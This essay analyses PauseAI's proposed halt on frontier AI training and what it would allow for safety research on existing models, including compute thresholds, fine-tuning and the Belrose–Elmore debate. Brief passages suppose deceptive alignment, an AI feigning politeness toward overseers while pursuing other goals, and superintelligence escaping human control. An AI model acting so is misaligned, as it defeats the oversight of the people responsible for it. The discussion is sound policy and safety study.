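# PauseAI's proposal and what it permits for safety research on existing frontier models

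## How PauseAI began and what it asked for in 2023

PauseAI is a campaign for an international halt to the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in May 2023. Its members want the halt to last until developers know how to build such models safely and the models are under democratic control. Nearly all existing AI would stay legal under their proposal.

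The details of PauseAI's proposal matter to AI safety researchers because they do much of their work on the strongest models they can get, and some of that work involves training. If governments adopted the proposal, no company could train a stronger model than the ones it already has. Whether researchers could still study those models, or alter one to test whether a method makes it safer, depends on exactly what would stop. Explaining that requires a few technical terms.

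A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run, examine or change the model. Developers produce the weights through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and training one takes an enormous amount of computation. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original run.

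Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces the outputs it does. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves, and may include deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Evaluators need a working model to question, and interpretability researchers usually need its weights too, but neither group needs anyone to train a new frontier model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further and changes its weights, so a rule against "training" might or might not cover it, depending on how the rule is drafted.

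### The letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause reached a wide public shortly before PauseAI existed. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

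The institute wanted AI research and development "refocused on making today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems more accurate, safe, interpretable" and better aligned. It expected laboratories to spend the pause working on existing models, which goes well beyond permitting that work. It also wanted them to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and it asked for robust public funding of technical safety research.

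The difficulty was defining "more powerful than GPT-4." Nine days later, staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. They added that they were not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

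That answer leaves it slightly unclear whether fine-tuning would be allowed. If regulators counted the computation in each training run separately, fine-tuning GPT-4 would fall far below the limit. If they added up all the computation used to train a model, fine-tuning would put GPT-4 slightly over the limit. The institute did not say which method it meant, but it wanted existing systems made safer and better aligned, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on all further training of them.

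The staff also conceded that the governance measures they hoped for, such as new regulators and an auditing system, would take longer than six months. They presented the pause as a way to build political will for those measures.

### A pause with no end date

Meindertsma had followed the debate about AI risk for about seven years, finding it interesting but abstract. Around the launch of GPT-4, he came to believe that the danger could arrive within his lifetime, and soon. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, he put his job on hold and started the organisation in Utrecht. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, attended by seven people by his count.

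He later explained how his demand differed from the letter's in an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (25 April 2024). PauseAI's pause would have no fixed length, lasting "as long as we need to make sure AI is safe". Like the letter's, it would cover only the largest models.

Under a six-month pause, a badly drafted rule that blocked a useful experiment would delay it by six months. But PauseAI's version cannot end until somebody learns how to build these systems safely, so a rule that stopped people from learning this would also keep the pause from ending.

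When Greenberg pressed him on what would count as safe enough, Meindertsma said "provably safe" AI, meaning a system with a mathematical guarantee against very dangerous behaviour, such as escaping human control or helping to make a biological weapon. Greenberg objected that some abilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that can find security holes in its user's code can find them in anybody's code, and it has no way to identify whose code it is reading. Meindertsma agreed, and said he was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system and could not yet define the conditions for ending the pause. He thought experts, including mathematicians, could write a workable standard, and that society would also have to agree on who would own and control the resulting AI. He defended the vagueness on the grounds that a pause, unlike superhuman AI, is reversible.

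PauseAI's *FAQ* describes its main demand as "an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. The institute had addressed its letter to companies, with government action as a fallback. Meindertsma told Greenberg that fines alone would not be enough and that governments had to make forbidden training physically difficult. He thought this feasible because so few firms make the necessary hardware. Nvidia designs nearly all the specialised chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Governments could therefore track the chips. Such controls would affect very large computations, as Meindertsma intended, but most work on an existing model uses far less computing power.

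### What Meindertsma said about safety research

Meindertsma made the fullest early statement of the case in a 2023 TIME article written with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to human survival. They start from the prospect of AI that can do almost any task as well as a person. They argue that such a system could do AI research, so it could improve its successors, which could improve theirs, and the process might end in a superintelligence that nobody can control. It could cause human extinction without hating anyone, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, much as people have wiped out animal species while producing food.

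The companies' answer is alignment, but Barten and Meindertsma are sceptical of it. People disagree about values, so it is unclear whose values a superintelligence should follow, and even a settled choice could have unforeseen side effects. Engineers also cannot reliably make current models do what anyone wants, and some models have pursued the wrong goal outside the limited conditions of their training. Humans usually solve such problems by trial and error, but Barten and Meindertsma argue that this method fails here because the first uncontrolled superintelligence could leave no chance to try again.

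They propose that governments prohibit the training of any model "with capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4". Regulators would judge this by the computation a training run requires, and would adjust the threshold over time because better methods achieve the same capabilities with less computation. The United States and the United Kingdom, where the leading laboratories are based, could act first and quickly. A treaty would follow, perhaps at the AI safety summit that Britain was planning for that autumn, and hardware controls would come later. Developers could exceed the limit only under the strictest requirements. The alignment problem would have to be "decisively solved", and governments would also have to deal with conflicts between human values and with unforeseen side effects.

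In their article, Barten and Meindertsma neither protect nor restrict safety research during the pause. They do not say who should solve the alignment problem in the meantime, or with which models. The only research programme they want governments to expand is on hardware regulation. Unlike the letter, their article has no passage about refocusing research on existing systems.

The ban's wording covers training, so interpretability work and evaluations on GPT-4 would have remained lawful. Whether fine-tuning was allowed would have depended on its likely effect on the model's capabilities. Training GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests would have been allowed because it would not have made the model more capable, but fine-tuning that made it markedly better at programming might have broken the rule. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because somebody has to predict what a training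 run will do before it happens, and Meindertsma himself told Greenberg that nobody knows how to predict a model's capabilities in advance.

In the interview, Greenberg listed technical safety work among the alternatives to a pause, and Meindertsma replied that people should definitely contribute to it. He said his primary reason for wanting a pause was to give safety researchers longer to work. "I just want to buy that group of people time," he said. It seems unlikely that he wanted to keep those researchers away from the models they study, but he was describing his purpose rather than proposing a rule. He did not say whether they could fine-tune a frontier model, who would hold the weights, or how large an experiment could be before it counted as forbidden training.

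Meindertsma said in the interview that all models then in use "would be completely legal, nothing would change", but he was describing the letter's six-month pause, not PauseAI's own demand, which he discussed afterwards. In April 2026, the wording in PauseAI's FAQ was the more guarded "almost all currently existing AI would be legal", with no explanation of which systems "almost" excludes and no mention of safety research. Any explanation has to come from the written proposal, which includes numerical thresholds and an international agency.

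Meindertsma also argued that evaluations before release are too weak a safeguard, because they still let a company create a dangerous model. Its weights may leak, as those of Meta's Llama did, and the evaluators may overlook something. People can also extend a finished model by connecting it to other software or giving it a long-term memory, which had already made GPT-4 considerably more powerful. None of these objections applies to evaluation as a form of research. But because finished models can be extended, halting training would not by itself stop existing models from becoming more capable, and Meindertsma did not say whether the pause should also cover such improvements.

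Meindertsma was open to other arrangements, such as a proposal by ControlAI, another advocacy group, to give one organisation the sole right to develop more capable frontier models. He thought that would probably be a much safer world, though he understood why people worried about so much power in one place, and he wanted any such organisation to be under democratic control.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

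Meindertsma no longer runs PauseAI but chairs its board, on which Barten also sits. Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer, took over as chief executive in December 2025. He had previously led the French branch, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes from about June 2026, gives the most detailed account of the organisation's size. They report more than fifteen national groups, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and around two hundred applications to volunteer each month. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and its remaining money was due to run out in October 2026. These are the organisation's own figures, in a text meant to attract donors. Its protests have grown. When Meindertsma spoke to Greenberg, the largest had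 drawn perhaps twenty people; about 300 marched in London in February 2026, though PauseAI organised that march jointly with groups mainly concerned with the harm AI does today. PauseAI still demands a binding treaty against training the most capable systems. Da Rui and Fournes call the treaty an instrument and write that they would back a better one if it appeared.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. In her Future of Life Institute profile, she writes that she founded it after the March 2023 letter, when she saw an approach nobody was trying. She describes its goal, which is close to Meindertsma's, as a treaty to pause frontier development until there is representative oversight and developers can proceed safely. It is a registered American charity with three employees, according to a staff member who commented on the June appeal. The volunteer advertisement *Local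 Group Leader* lists it as active in 20 American cities. By spring 2026, PauseAI US had counted 194 meetings with lawmakers.

The relationship between PauseAI and PauseAI US is less clear than their legal status. PauseAI's website lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, while da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Several readers of the appeal were dissatisfied with that sentence. One wanted a franker history of how the two organisations had developed together, and another pointed out that with such similar names the public will credit or blame each for what the other does. The separation matters for safety research because Elmore has argued about work on existing models far more than Meindertsma has, and she does so on behalf of PauseAI US.

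## What the written proposal allows, from its early versions to 2026

PauseAI keeps its demand on a single web page, which it has revised at least twice since late 2024. In the version of 9 October 2024, it called for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (PauseAI, 2024). It said individual countries, especially the United States, could act immediately. But it doubted that any country or company would give up a competitive advantage for long unless its rivals did too, so most of the page lists measures for a global treaty.

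The treaty would set up an international agency resembling the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval for any new training run on a model above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters (the model's individual weights). They would also need approval to make a model available for use, and evaluators would test it first. The only treaty measure PauseAI wrote about safety research is that the agency would hold periodic meetings on its progress. In both the October 2024 version and the next one, PauseAI gave the agency no laboratory or research budget and included no exemption for researchers.

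The proposal sets a second limit far above the approval size. Nobody may train a general AI system beyond this limit unless its safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI accepts that such a guarantee may never be possible, because the alignment problem may have no solution. In the 2024 version, a model was over the limit if it had more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters, its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), or its capabilities were likely to exceed GPT-4's.

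GPT-4 may have exceeded the computation limit. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a page about enforcement, lists the hardware behind GPT-4 as 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At a third of that speed, which is realistic for a large training run, 25,000 of them would pass the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six and a half weeks. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 for longer than that, the model was over the limit from the start.

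### From GPT-4 to a test score

In the 4 February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) removed GPT-4 from the wording. The pause now applied to "the most powerful general AI systems", and the capability test became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The parameter and computation limits did not change, and the capability limit stayed roughly the same, because OpenAI had reported an MMLU score of 86.4% for GPT-4.

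A benchmark score is easier to check than a comparison with GPT-4, but MMLU is an odd choice because it mostly measures how much a model knows. A model that is excellent at breaking into computers but poor at law and medicine might well score under 86%, while a harmless model with encyclopaedic knowledge would score above it.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that the proposal includes a capability test because better algorithms and data can make a small model dangerous, and limits on size and computation would miss it. PauseAI concedes that a cap on capabilities is hard to enforce, because regulators would have to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

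PauseAI deliberately left out a definition of "general" AI and relies on the same three tests instead. It does not want to restrict narrow systems, such as the image classifiers that doctors use for diagnosis, and it expects nearly all of them to be too small to be affected. The ban would not cover these small systems, but the approval rule applies to "AI models" above the chosen size and does not mention generality, so a diagnostic model with two billion parameters would still need the agency's permission.

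The other 2025 changes concern how to get a treaty. Three AI safety summits had produced nothing binding, and PauseAI now wanted a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto.

By April 2026 PauseAI had added a different kind of veto. PauseAI (2026), which calls the agency the AI Safety Agency, would let a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries block the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. The coalition could also object to details, such as the instructions developers give the system or the values they instil in it. This partly explains what "democratic control" would mean. The veto hardly affects research on today's models, because it concerns systems that nobody may build during the pause. It would matter to alignment researchers afterwards, because governments would have a say in whose values a superintelligence should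 follow, a question Barten and Meindertsma raised in 2023.

### Models already past the limit

The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so the limits PauseAI set at about the level of a 2023 model are now well below the frontier. Under those limits, a developer could not retrain the model it already sells from scratch unless it could first guarantee the result. This applies even if the retraining is meant to make the model safer, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

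PauseAI does not ask anyone to delete existing models. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal include no measure on destroying, handing over or guarding weights, and the approval rule for training covers only "new" runs.

It is less certain whether the public could keep using these models. PauseAI did not limit the approval requirement to new deployments, so the agency might also review models already on sale. It would allow deployment only if a model had no dangerous capabilities, and PauseAI elsewhere lists manipulating humans, planning strategically and writing code as examples of these. Every leading chatbot writes code, so an agency that applied the examples literally would have to withdraw them all. This may be the best available explanation for why PauseAI says that "almost" all existing AI would stay legal. PauseAI probably had a higher degree of these abilities in mind, since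 it leaves the actual list to future standards and expects the list to change. If a model were withdrawn from sale, its owner would still have the weights and could go on studying them.

### Reading, testing and sharing a model

Applying a campaign page to particular experiments is a little unfair, because PauseAI expects any real pause to be a political compromise. Da Rui and Fournes also write that their organisation does not typically draft policy, which they regard as the work of groups such as ControlAI and MIRI. PauseAI's shorter statements of the demand are even less precise. Its *Theory of Change* summarises the proposal as a global halt to frontier AI "development", which could cover much more than training. A government that adopted the proposal would still have to decide which experiments to stop, and the February 2025 wording is clearer about some than others.

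Interpretability is the easiest case, and the wording allows it because researchers leave the model's weights unchanged. But many of them also train a sparse autoencoder, a helper network that splits the model's internal activity into separate features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. Its parameter count is about twice the number of features multiplied by the width of the model's internal signal. A model with 70 billion parameters typically has a width of 8,192, so even a modest 65,536 features would give the autoencoder 1.07 billion parameters, which is over the suggested threshold for requiring approval. The agency would presumably approve it, because it can only describe another model, but the researchers would have to ask.

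Enforcement could also restrict more work than the rule itself does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing resources. One method PauseAI describes is firmware that requires a licence to use a chip beyond a set number of cycles. A count of cycles does not distinguish training from other work, so interpretability researchers who train nothing might need licences too. Whether they would depends on the number of cycles allowed, which PauseAI has not proposed.

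PauseAI's proposal requires red-teaming. Independent testers must establish whether a model has dangerous capabilities before the agency approves its deployment. They need access to the model to do this, so giving them access cannot count as deployment; otherwise no model could be approved.

The scope of that exception is unclear. A university group might want to study a frontier model's weights for a year, with no deployment decision pending. PauseAI does not define deployment. Publishing the weights would surely count as deployment, but lending them to a named group under supervision might not. If lending did count, outside researchers would lose access to the models with dangerous capabilities, which they have most reason to study, while the developer's own staff would keep it. Elmore expects independent investigators to be able to study the models during a pause, but neither the 2024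 nor the 2025 version would oblige a company to give them access.

### Changing a model, or training a small one

Fine-tuning is where the wording causes most trouble, even though the computation involved is tiny. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on its way through the model and about four more to work out how the weights should change. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens, this gives:

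6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

About 240,000 such jobs would add up to 10²⁵ FLOP. But researchers would need approval, because the model is seventy times the suggested size threshold and fine-tuning it is a new training run in the ordinary sense.

Whether the agency could give approval depends on the second limit. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, has 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is under the computation limit, and fine-tuning adds less than 0.001%. But its MMLU score was 86% by Meta's figures, exactly at the capability limit. As under Barten and Meindertsma's 2023 wording, the answer depends on what the fine-tuning does. The agency could approve refusal training, which should not change the score, but further training on textbooks might raise it to 87%, and then the ban would apply.

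A frontier model of 2026 is a harder case because it is already over the limit when safety researchers start work on it. PauseAI's limits apply to models, not individual training runs. A model counts as "general AI" if its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody may train general AI without a guarantee of safety. Read literally, this bars even the smallest amount of further training on a frontier model, since nobody can give such a guarantee.

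"Training" could also mean making a new model, in which case the ban would not cover fine-tuning and only the approval rule would apply. PauseAI's verification methods fit this milder reading better, since they include energy monitoring and data-centre inspections, which work for enormous computations but would not detect 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The milder reading also fits the purpose of the pause, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not bring superintelligence closer. But PauseAI has not said which meaning it intends, so the status of fine-tuning a frontier model is unclear.

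The researchers' purpose makes no difference under either reading. Some safety researchers fine-tune a model to remove a fault, such as a tendency to deceive its users. Others deliberately add a fault to test whether their methods can detect it. Under the literal reading, the second group is worse off, because nobody can guarantee the safety of a model they have just trained to deceive. If only the approval rule applies, the agency could permit the experiment on condition that the altered model stays in the laboratory, but PauseAI has not listed grounds for granting or refusing approval.

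MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence has a clearer rule, with a separate limit for post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. The treaty would require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP, prohibit post-training above 10²³ and prohibit all training above 10²⁴, which is a tenth of PauseAI's computation limit. The fine-tuning job of 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is far below all three thresholds, so it would not even need monitoring. Although the treaty's overall limit is stricter than PauseAI's, it is easier on safety researchers on this point because it limits post-training separately.

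Training a small model for study needs approval under PauseAI's proposal. Suppose researchers want a model with 7 billion parameters and train it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than one per cent of 10²⁵. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model at the same scale in 2023, and it scored about 45% on MMLU, so a model of this scale falls far below the ban's thresholds. It would still be large enough to need approval, as would even the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

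PauseAI presents approval partly as a way for alignment researchers to learn from bigger systems, but the size threshold it suggests would also cover small ones. A careful study may compare dozens of small models that differ in one respect, and it would be badly slowed if each training run took months to approve. One permit could cover the whole study, but PauseAI has not specified a procedure. Since it offers one billion only as an example, a government could choose a higher number without departing from the proposal.

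Outside the treaty, PauseAI also wants governments to slow AI down by banning training on copyrighted material. This less conspicuous measure might be a bigger obstacle to safety research. Researchers usually train language models on web text, much of it copyrighted, and PauseAI makes no exception for them. A strict ban would apply to fine-tuning data and to models of any size, including those too small to need the agency's approval.

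### Publishing a method

Some safety findings also make models more efficient. An interpretability researcher might discover that large parts of a model do nothing useful and that removing them would make it cheaper to run. The treaty measures would let her publish this. But PauseAI's long-term policies include limits on publishing training algorithms and runtime improvements (changes in how people use a finished model). PauseAI reasons that training gets cheaper every year and that a superintelligence may one day cost a few thousand dollars to train. It writes that governments "should consider" such limits, so her paper is lawful for now, but its later status is unclear.

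Elsewhere, to prevent small models from becoming dangerous, PauseAI supports pausing the relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements, not just their publication. As an example of a training improvement, it cites ALBERT, a language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT with an eighteenth of the parameters. Its examples of runtime improvements include AutoGPT, which turns a chatbot into an agent that can browse the web and send emails, and chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

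Safety methods would be hard to separate from other methods. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models better at difficult problems, and it also gives safety researchers a written record to check for signs of deception. Alignment researchers developed fine-tuning on human ratings to make models follow people's wishes, and it also helped turn language models into commercial products. A regulator who restricted everything that improves performance would have restricted both methods.

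PauseAI has changed its view, or at least its emphasis, on how such limits might work. In 2024 and 2025 it compared them with the law on illegal pornography, specifying in *Building the Pause Button* child pornography, which is illegal to make, distribute or possess. In 2026 it pointed to biosecurity, where it thinks limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. Biosecurity is a much better model for safety research because biologists can keep working on a dangerous result and share it with colleagues who need it, but withhold the details from everyone else.

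## The dispute of 2023 and 2024 over whether existing models are enough

A pause that let safety researchers study every existing model could still hold them back if those models are the wrong ones to learn from. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, written in September 2023 for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. She argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas only on "models like GPT-4 or weaker". She mentions PauseAI's proposal in a footnote.

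### Why Belrose expected worse research

Belrose thought a pause would break the feedback loop that engineers rely on. They hardly ever get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and look again. In her view, GPT-4 left researchers too little to correct because they could already align it pretty well. She regards jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into saying something its developer has forbidden, as a failure of robustness rather than alignment. Con artists can fool well-meaning people too, and she considers an assistant that tries hard to do what you want aligned even if a stranger can trick it. Jailbreaks aside, she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned.

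She also noticed that the most successful alignment methods had made models more useful. Her examples include fine-tuning on human ratings and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. She concluded that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, and that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capabilities research is paused.

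Her evidence came from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose model to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thought the results were poor. MIRI, which led the theoretical work, had since admitted failure. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had mostly assumed that programmers would write an AI's values by hand, whereas current models learn them from data. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because nobody can test them.

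Hardware improvements during a pause could widen the gap between the models researchers study and the next ones. Belrose assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, the first new model might be far beyond anything researchers had worked on, and methods that worked on the old models might fail on it. PauseAI replies that it would also pause relevant hardware improvements, and would not allow training to resume until people knew how to build safe AI.

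Belrose predicted that safety researchers would need government approval during a pause, because officials would want to check whether their work made models more capable. She thought this would slow them down the way the FDA slows medical research. She listed the approval requirement among the side effects of a pause as real governments would run it, but PauseAI's proposal deliberately includes one, at least for training runs above its suggested size threshold.

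### The replies, and Karnofsky's view

Several commenters on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* disputed the claim about research. David Manheim, who argued in the same debate for stronger international regulation, told Belrose that a number of them had already called it suspect. One commenter thought GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses on alignment and interpretability, or about five years of empirical work. Another said the early field had achieved so little largely because very few people worked in it. An alignment researcher who did not use language models at all asked Belrose whether she really believed no useful research was left to do.

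In her reply, Belrose conceded that she did not literally expect researchers to go back to pure theory. But she saw the years before 2020 as a warning about alignment research that has no feedback loop with capabilities, and she still expected the work to get considerably worse.

The historical comparison seems weak even in this milder form. It shows that having a capable model to experiment on is much better than having none. One commenter who favoured empirical work preferred one year of current progress to ten years of research from before 2018. But a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, so Belrose needed to show how much they would lose by not having its successor, and evidence from before 2020 doesn't show this.

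It is harder to say whether lessons from a weaker model carry over to a stronger one. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes doubted that polite language models were a sign of progress, because training them to be polite might produce deceptive alignment, in which an AI says nice things to the people who have power over it while pursuing other goals. If they are right, GPT-4's good behaviour proves little, and Belrose was wrong to treat the work of aligning it as nearly finished. But their argument does not fully support a pause. If only a very capable AI can hide its goals, researchers who have only weaker models may find no deception to study.

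Some of Belrose's other arguments count against her here. She holds that new abilities in language models develop gradually and predictably if researchers measure them suitably. If so, a weaker model should show early traces of what a stronger one will do. She also calls neural networks "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do with a brain. Researchers with that access to GPT-4 would have had plenty to investigate, but OpenAI did not release the weights.

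Research quality was only part of Belrose's case. In the comments she put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent, and the chance of tyranny if a global pause worked at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. She accepted that such a pause might help alignment research somewhat, but given those estimates, no plausible gain in safety research would have persuaded her to support it.

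Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came to nearly the opposite view in the same year. He thought the leading models of 2023 were already good enough for people to learn a huge amount about alignment by studying them. He also could not rule out that a modestly larger model, or better ways of using an existing one, would pose catastrophic risks. If everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once. The pause he described covered general improvements in capability, the most relevant hardware and the algorithms that would contribute to progress, but it would have allowed narrower work such as making models resist jailbreaks. He admitted the line between the two would be hard to draw.

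Karnofsky thought even decades might not be enough time for the necessary breakthroughs, and he was unsure whether the partial pause that governments might really adopt would help. He did not say that existing models would be enough. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, though those interests would, if anything, push him the other way.

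A pause that began now would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, so they would no longer be limited to "GPT-4 or weaker". But Belrose could make the same argument about any frontier, because a pause at any point would keep researchers from studying the next model.

### PauseAI's answer

PauseAI acknowledges this objection on its page about how a pause might go wrong. It says that most people think some step-by-step alignment work is necessary, and that if a pause without exceptions prevented this work, someone who cared about neither safety nor the pause might eventually build a dangerous AI. PauseAI gives this as one reason to let its proposed agency make exceptions, so that researchers could study larger models if someone can assure that those models are safe.

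The usefulness of the research exception depends on how much assurance of safety the agency would require. Belrose argues that researchers need stronger models to learn how to make them safe. If the agency approves a stronger model only after somebody has shown that it will be safe, researchers must already know what they hoped to learn from it. The written proposal sets this standard by demanding a guarantee. PauseAI would also end the pause when developers know how to build safe AI, so the exception would become available at about the time the pause ended and researchers no longer needed it.

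A weaker standard would avoid this circularity. It is easier to show that one training run is very unlikely to cause a disaster than to show how to build safe AI in general. For instance, the new model might be only slightly larger than one that people had studied for years, and the developer might keep it on computers with no outside connection. Under a similar plan from Karnofsky, the world would develop AI a little further once it was clear how to do so with negligible catastrophic risk, then pause again, perhaps repeating this for decades.

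PauseAI could adopt such a rule, but it would have to accept a low risk instead of asking for a guarantee, as it does now. Meindertsma might resist, since he said on Clearer Thinking that a dangerous model is a threat even before release. So PauseAI's current answer assumes the assurance that the research is supposed to provide.

If people can neither assure the safety of larger models nor make enough progress on alignment, PauseAI suggests that they could try to augment human intelligence through other technologies, which the page does not name. This fallback shows that PauseAI has considered the possibility that its exception for research will never be used.

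### What Elmore would leave open

Elmore has discussed the matter at much greater length in interviews. In 2023, she and Daniel Filan discussed the alignment community's shift "from proving things about alignment to messing around with ML models". Her fullest account is in *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, a podcast interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 29 February 2024.

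The clearest statement about safety research in that interview probably came from the host, Gus Docker, though the machine-made transcript does not identify the speakers. The speaker describes a pause that "excludes work on AI safety" and general work on hardware and software, and covers only frontier models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Elmore replied that this was the example PauseAI generally gives, but that PauseAI was not committed to exempting other areas and might support restrictions on hardware or algorithms. Her goal was that nobody should develop dangerous capabilities before people can mitigate the danger, and she did not think it was up to campaigners to write the exact policy.

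So she accepted an exemption for safety research without defining it. It cannot cover everything a company calls safety research, because she then rejected the idea that companies should build stronger models for that purpose. The natural reading is that researchers may keep working with existing models, but a company could not exempt a new frontier model by calling it a safety project.

Elmore was a little more precise in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, recorded shortly before a protest at OpenAI on 12 February 2024. She defined the pause as covering the development of AI more advanced than what already existed, by which she meant training that takes "significantly more resources". Under that definition, safety researchers could fine-tune a frontier model. She was speaking informally and did not mention fine-tuning, but her wording is more permissive than the literal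 text of PauseAI's proposal.

### Whether safety research has to build new models

Docker told Elmore that safety researchers at the leading companies say they need the most advanced models to test whether their methods work, which is a general form of Belrose's objection. Elmore said she was no expert but found this suspicious, because the kind of research that requires building models also earns the companies billions of dollars. She did not think the researchers were insincere, or that money was the only temptation. She said they also value their standing among people who care about AI safety, and enjoy the work, which feels more productive than depressing theoretical work that goes nowhere.

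These are reasons to check the companies' claim carefully, but they don't show that it is false, since a method can be profitable, enjoyable and necessary at once. Elmore partly conceded this when she said that the empirical approach had a place but that she wasn't willing to rely on it alone.

Her better argument was for starting with small models. She asked why interpretability researchers should need the largest models when they do not understand the smallest, and she thought people could learn a lot from models that had been around long enough to seem safe. She granted that a larger model would have a more complex picture of the world to study. Her argument is persuasive for interpretability, because a method that cannot explain a small model is unlikely to explain a big one. It is less persuasive for studying deception or long-term planning, which a small model may be unable to do at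 all.

Elmore also hoped for progress from work that does not depend on frontier models. She mentioned the programme of the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, which aims at AI that is safe by design. She admitted that she did not really understand why it would be safer and was relying on other people's enthusiasm. Docker reminded her that MIRI had tried theory and been disappointed. She answered that MIRI was a small group working in isolation, often in secret, so its disappointment might be only weak evidence against theoretical work.

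The Inside View's host, Michaël Trazzi, asked whether anyone in the past twenty years had advanced safety without advancing capabilities. Elmore asked whether researchers had made the progress they needed by any method, and Trazzi agreed that they had not. She said that theory might still produce results and that people could start over and look for safer architectures. She expected this research to go very differently with the money and attention of a project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, than it had before 2017.

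She presented this as a guess. Nobody has funded theoretical alignment research on that scale, so its poor record neither refutes nor supports her. When a listener asked what level of investment in safety would make a pause unnecessary, she declined to name a sum or a number of researchers. She could imagine a breakthrough that would lead her to stop campaigning, such as a way to predict what a model will do from its weights without running it, but she thought the problem might have no solution.

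### The surgical pause

If stronger models improve safety research, one compromise is to pause later, which Alexander calls a "surgical pause". Developers would continue until just before they could build dangerous AI, then stop for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed. If China were two years behind, he writes, the right length would be 1.9999 years. Researchers would use the pause to study the most informative models that anyone could safely build. He concedes that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is, and reports that supporters of the idea recommend being very conservative about both.

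A commenter on Belrose's essay suggested a numerical version, a ceiling on training computation starting at about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 and doubling every year. It would have reached 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, eighty times PauseAI's limit. The rising ceiling would give alignment researchers steadily stronger models, but it would also bring the world closer to a threshold whose location nobody knows.

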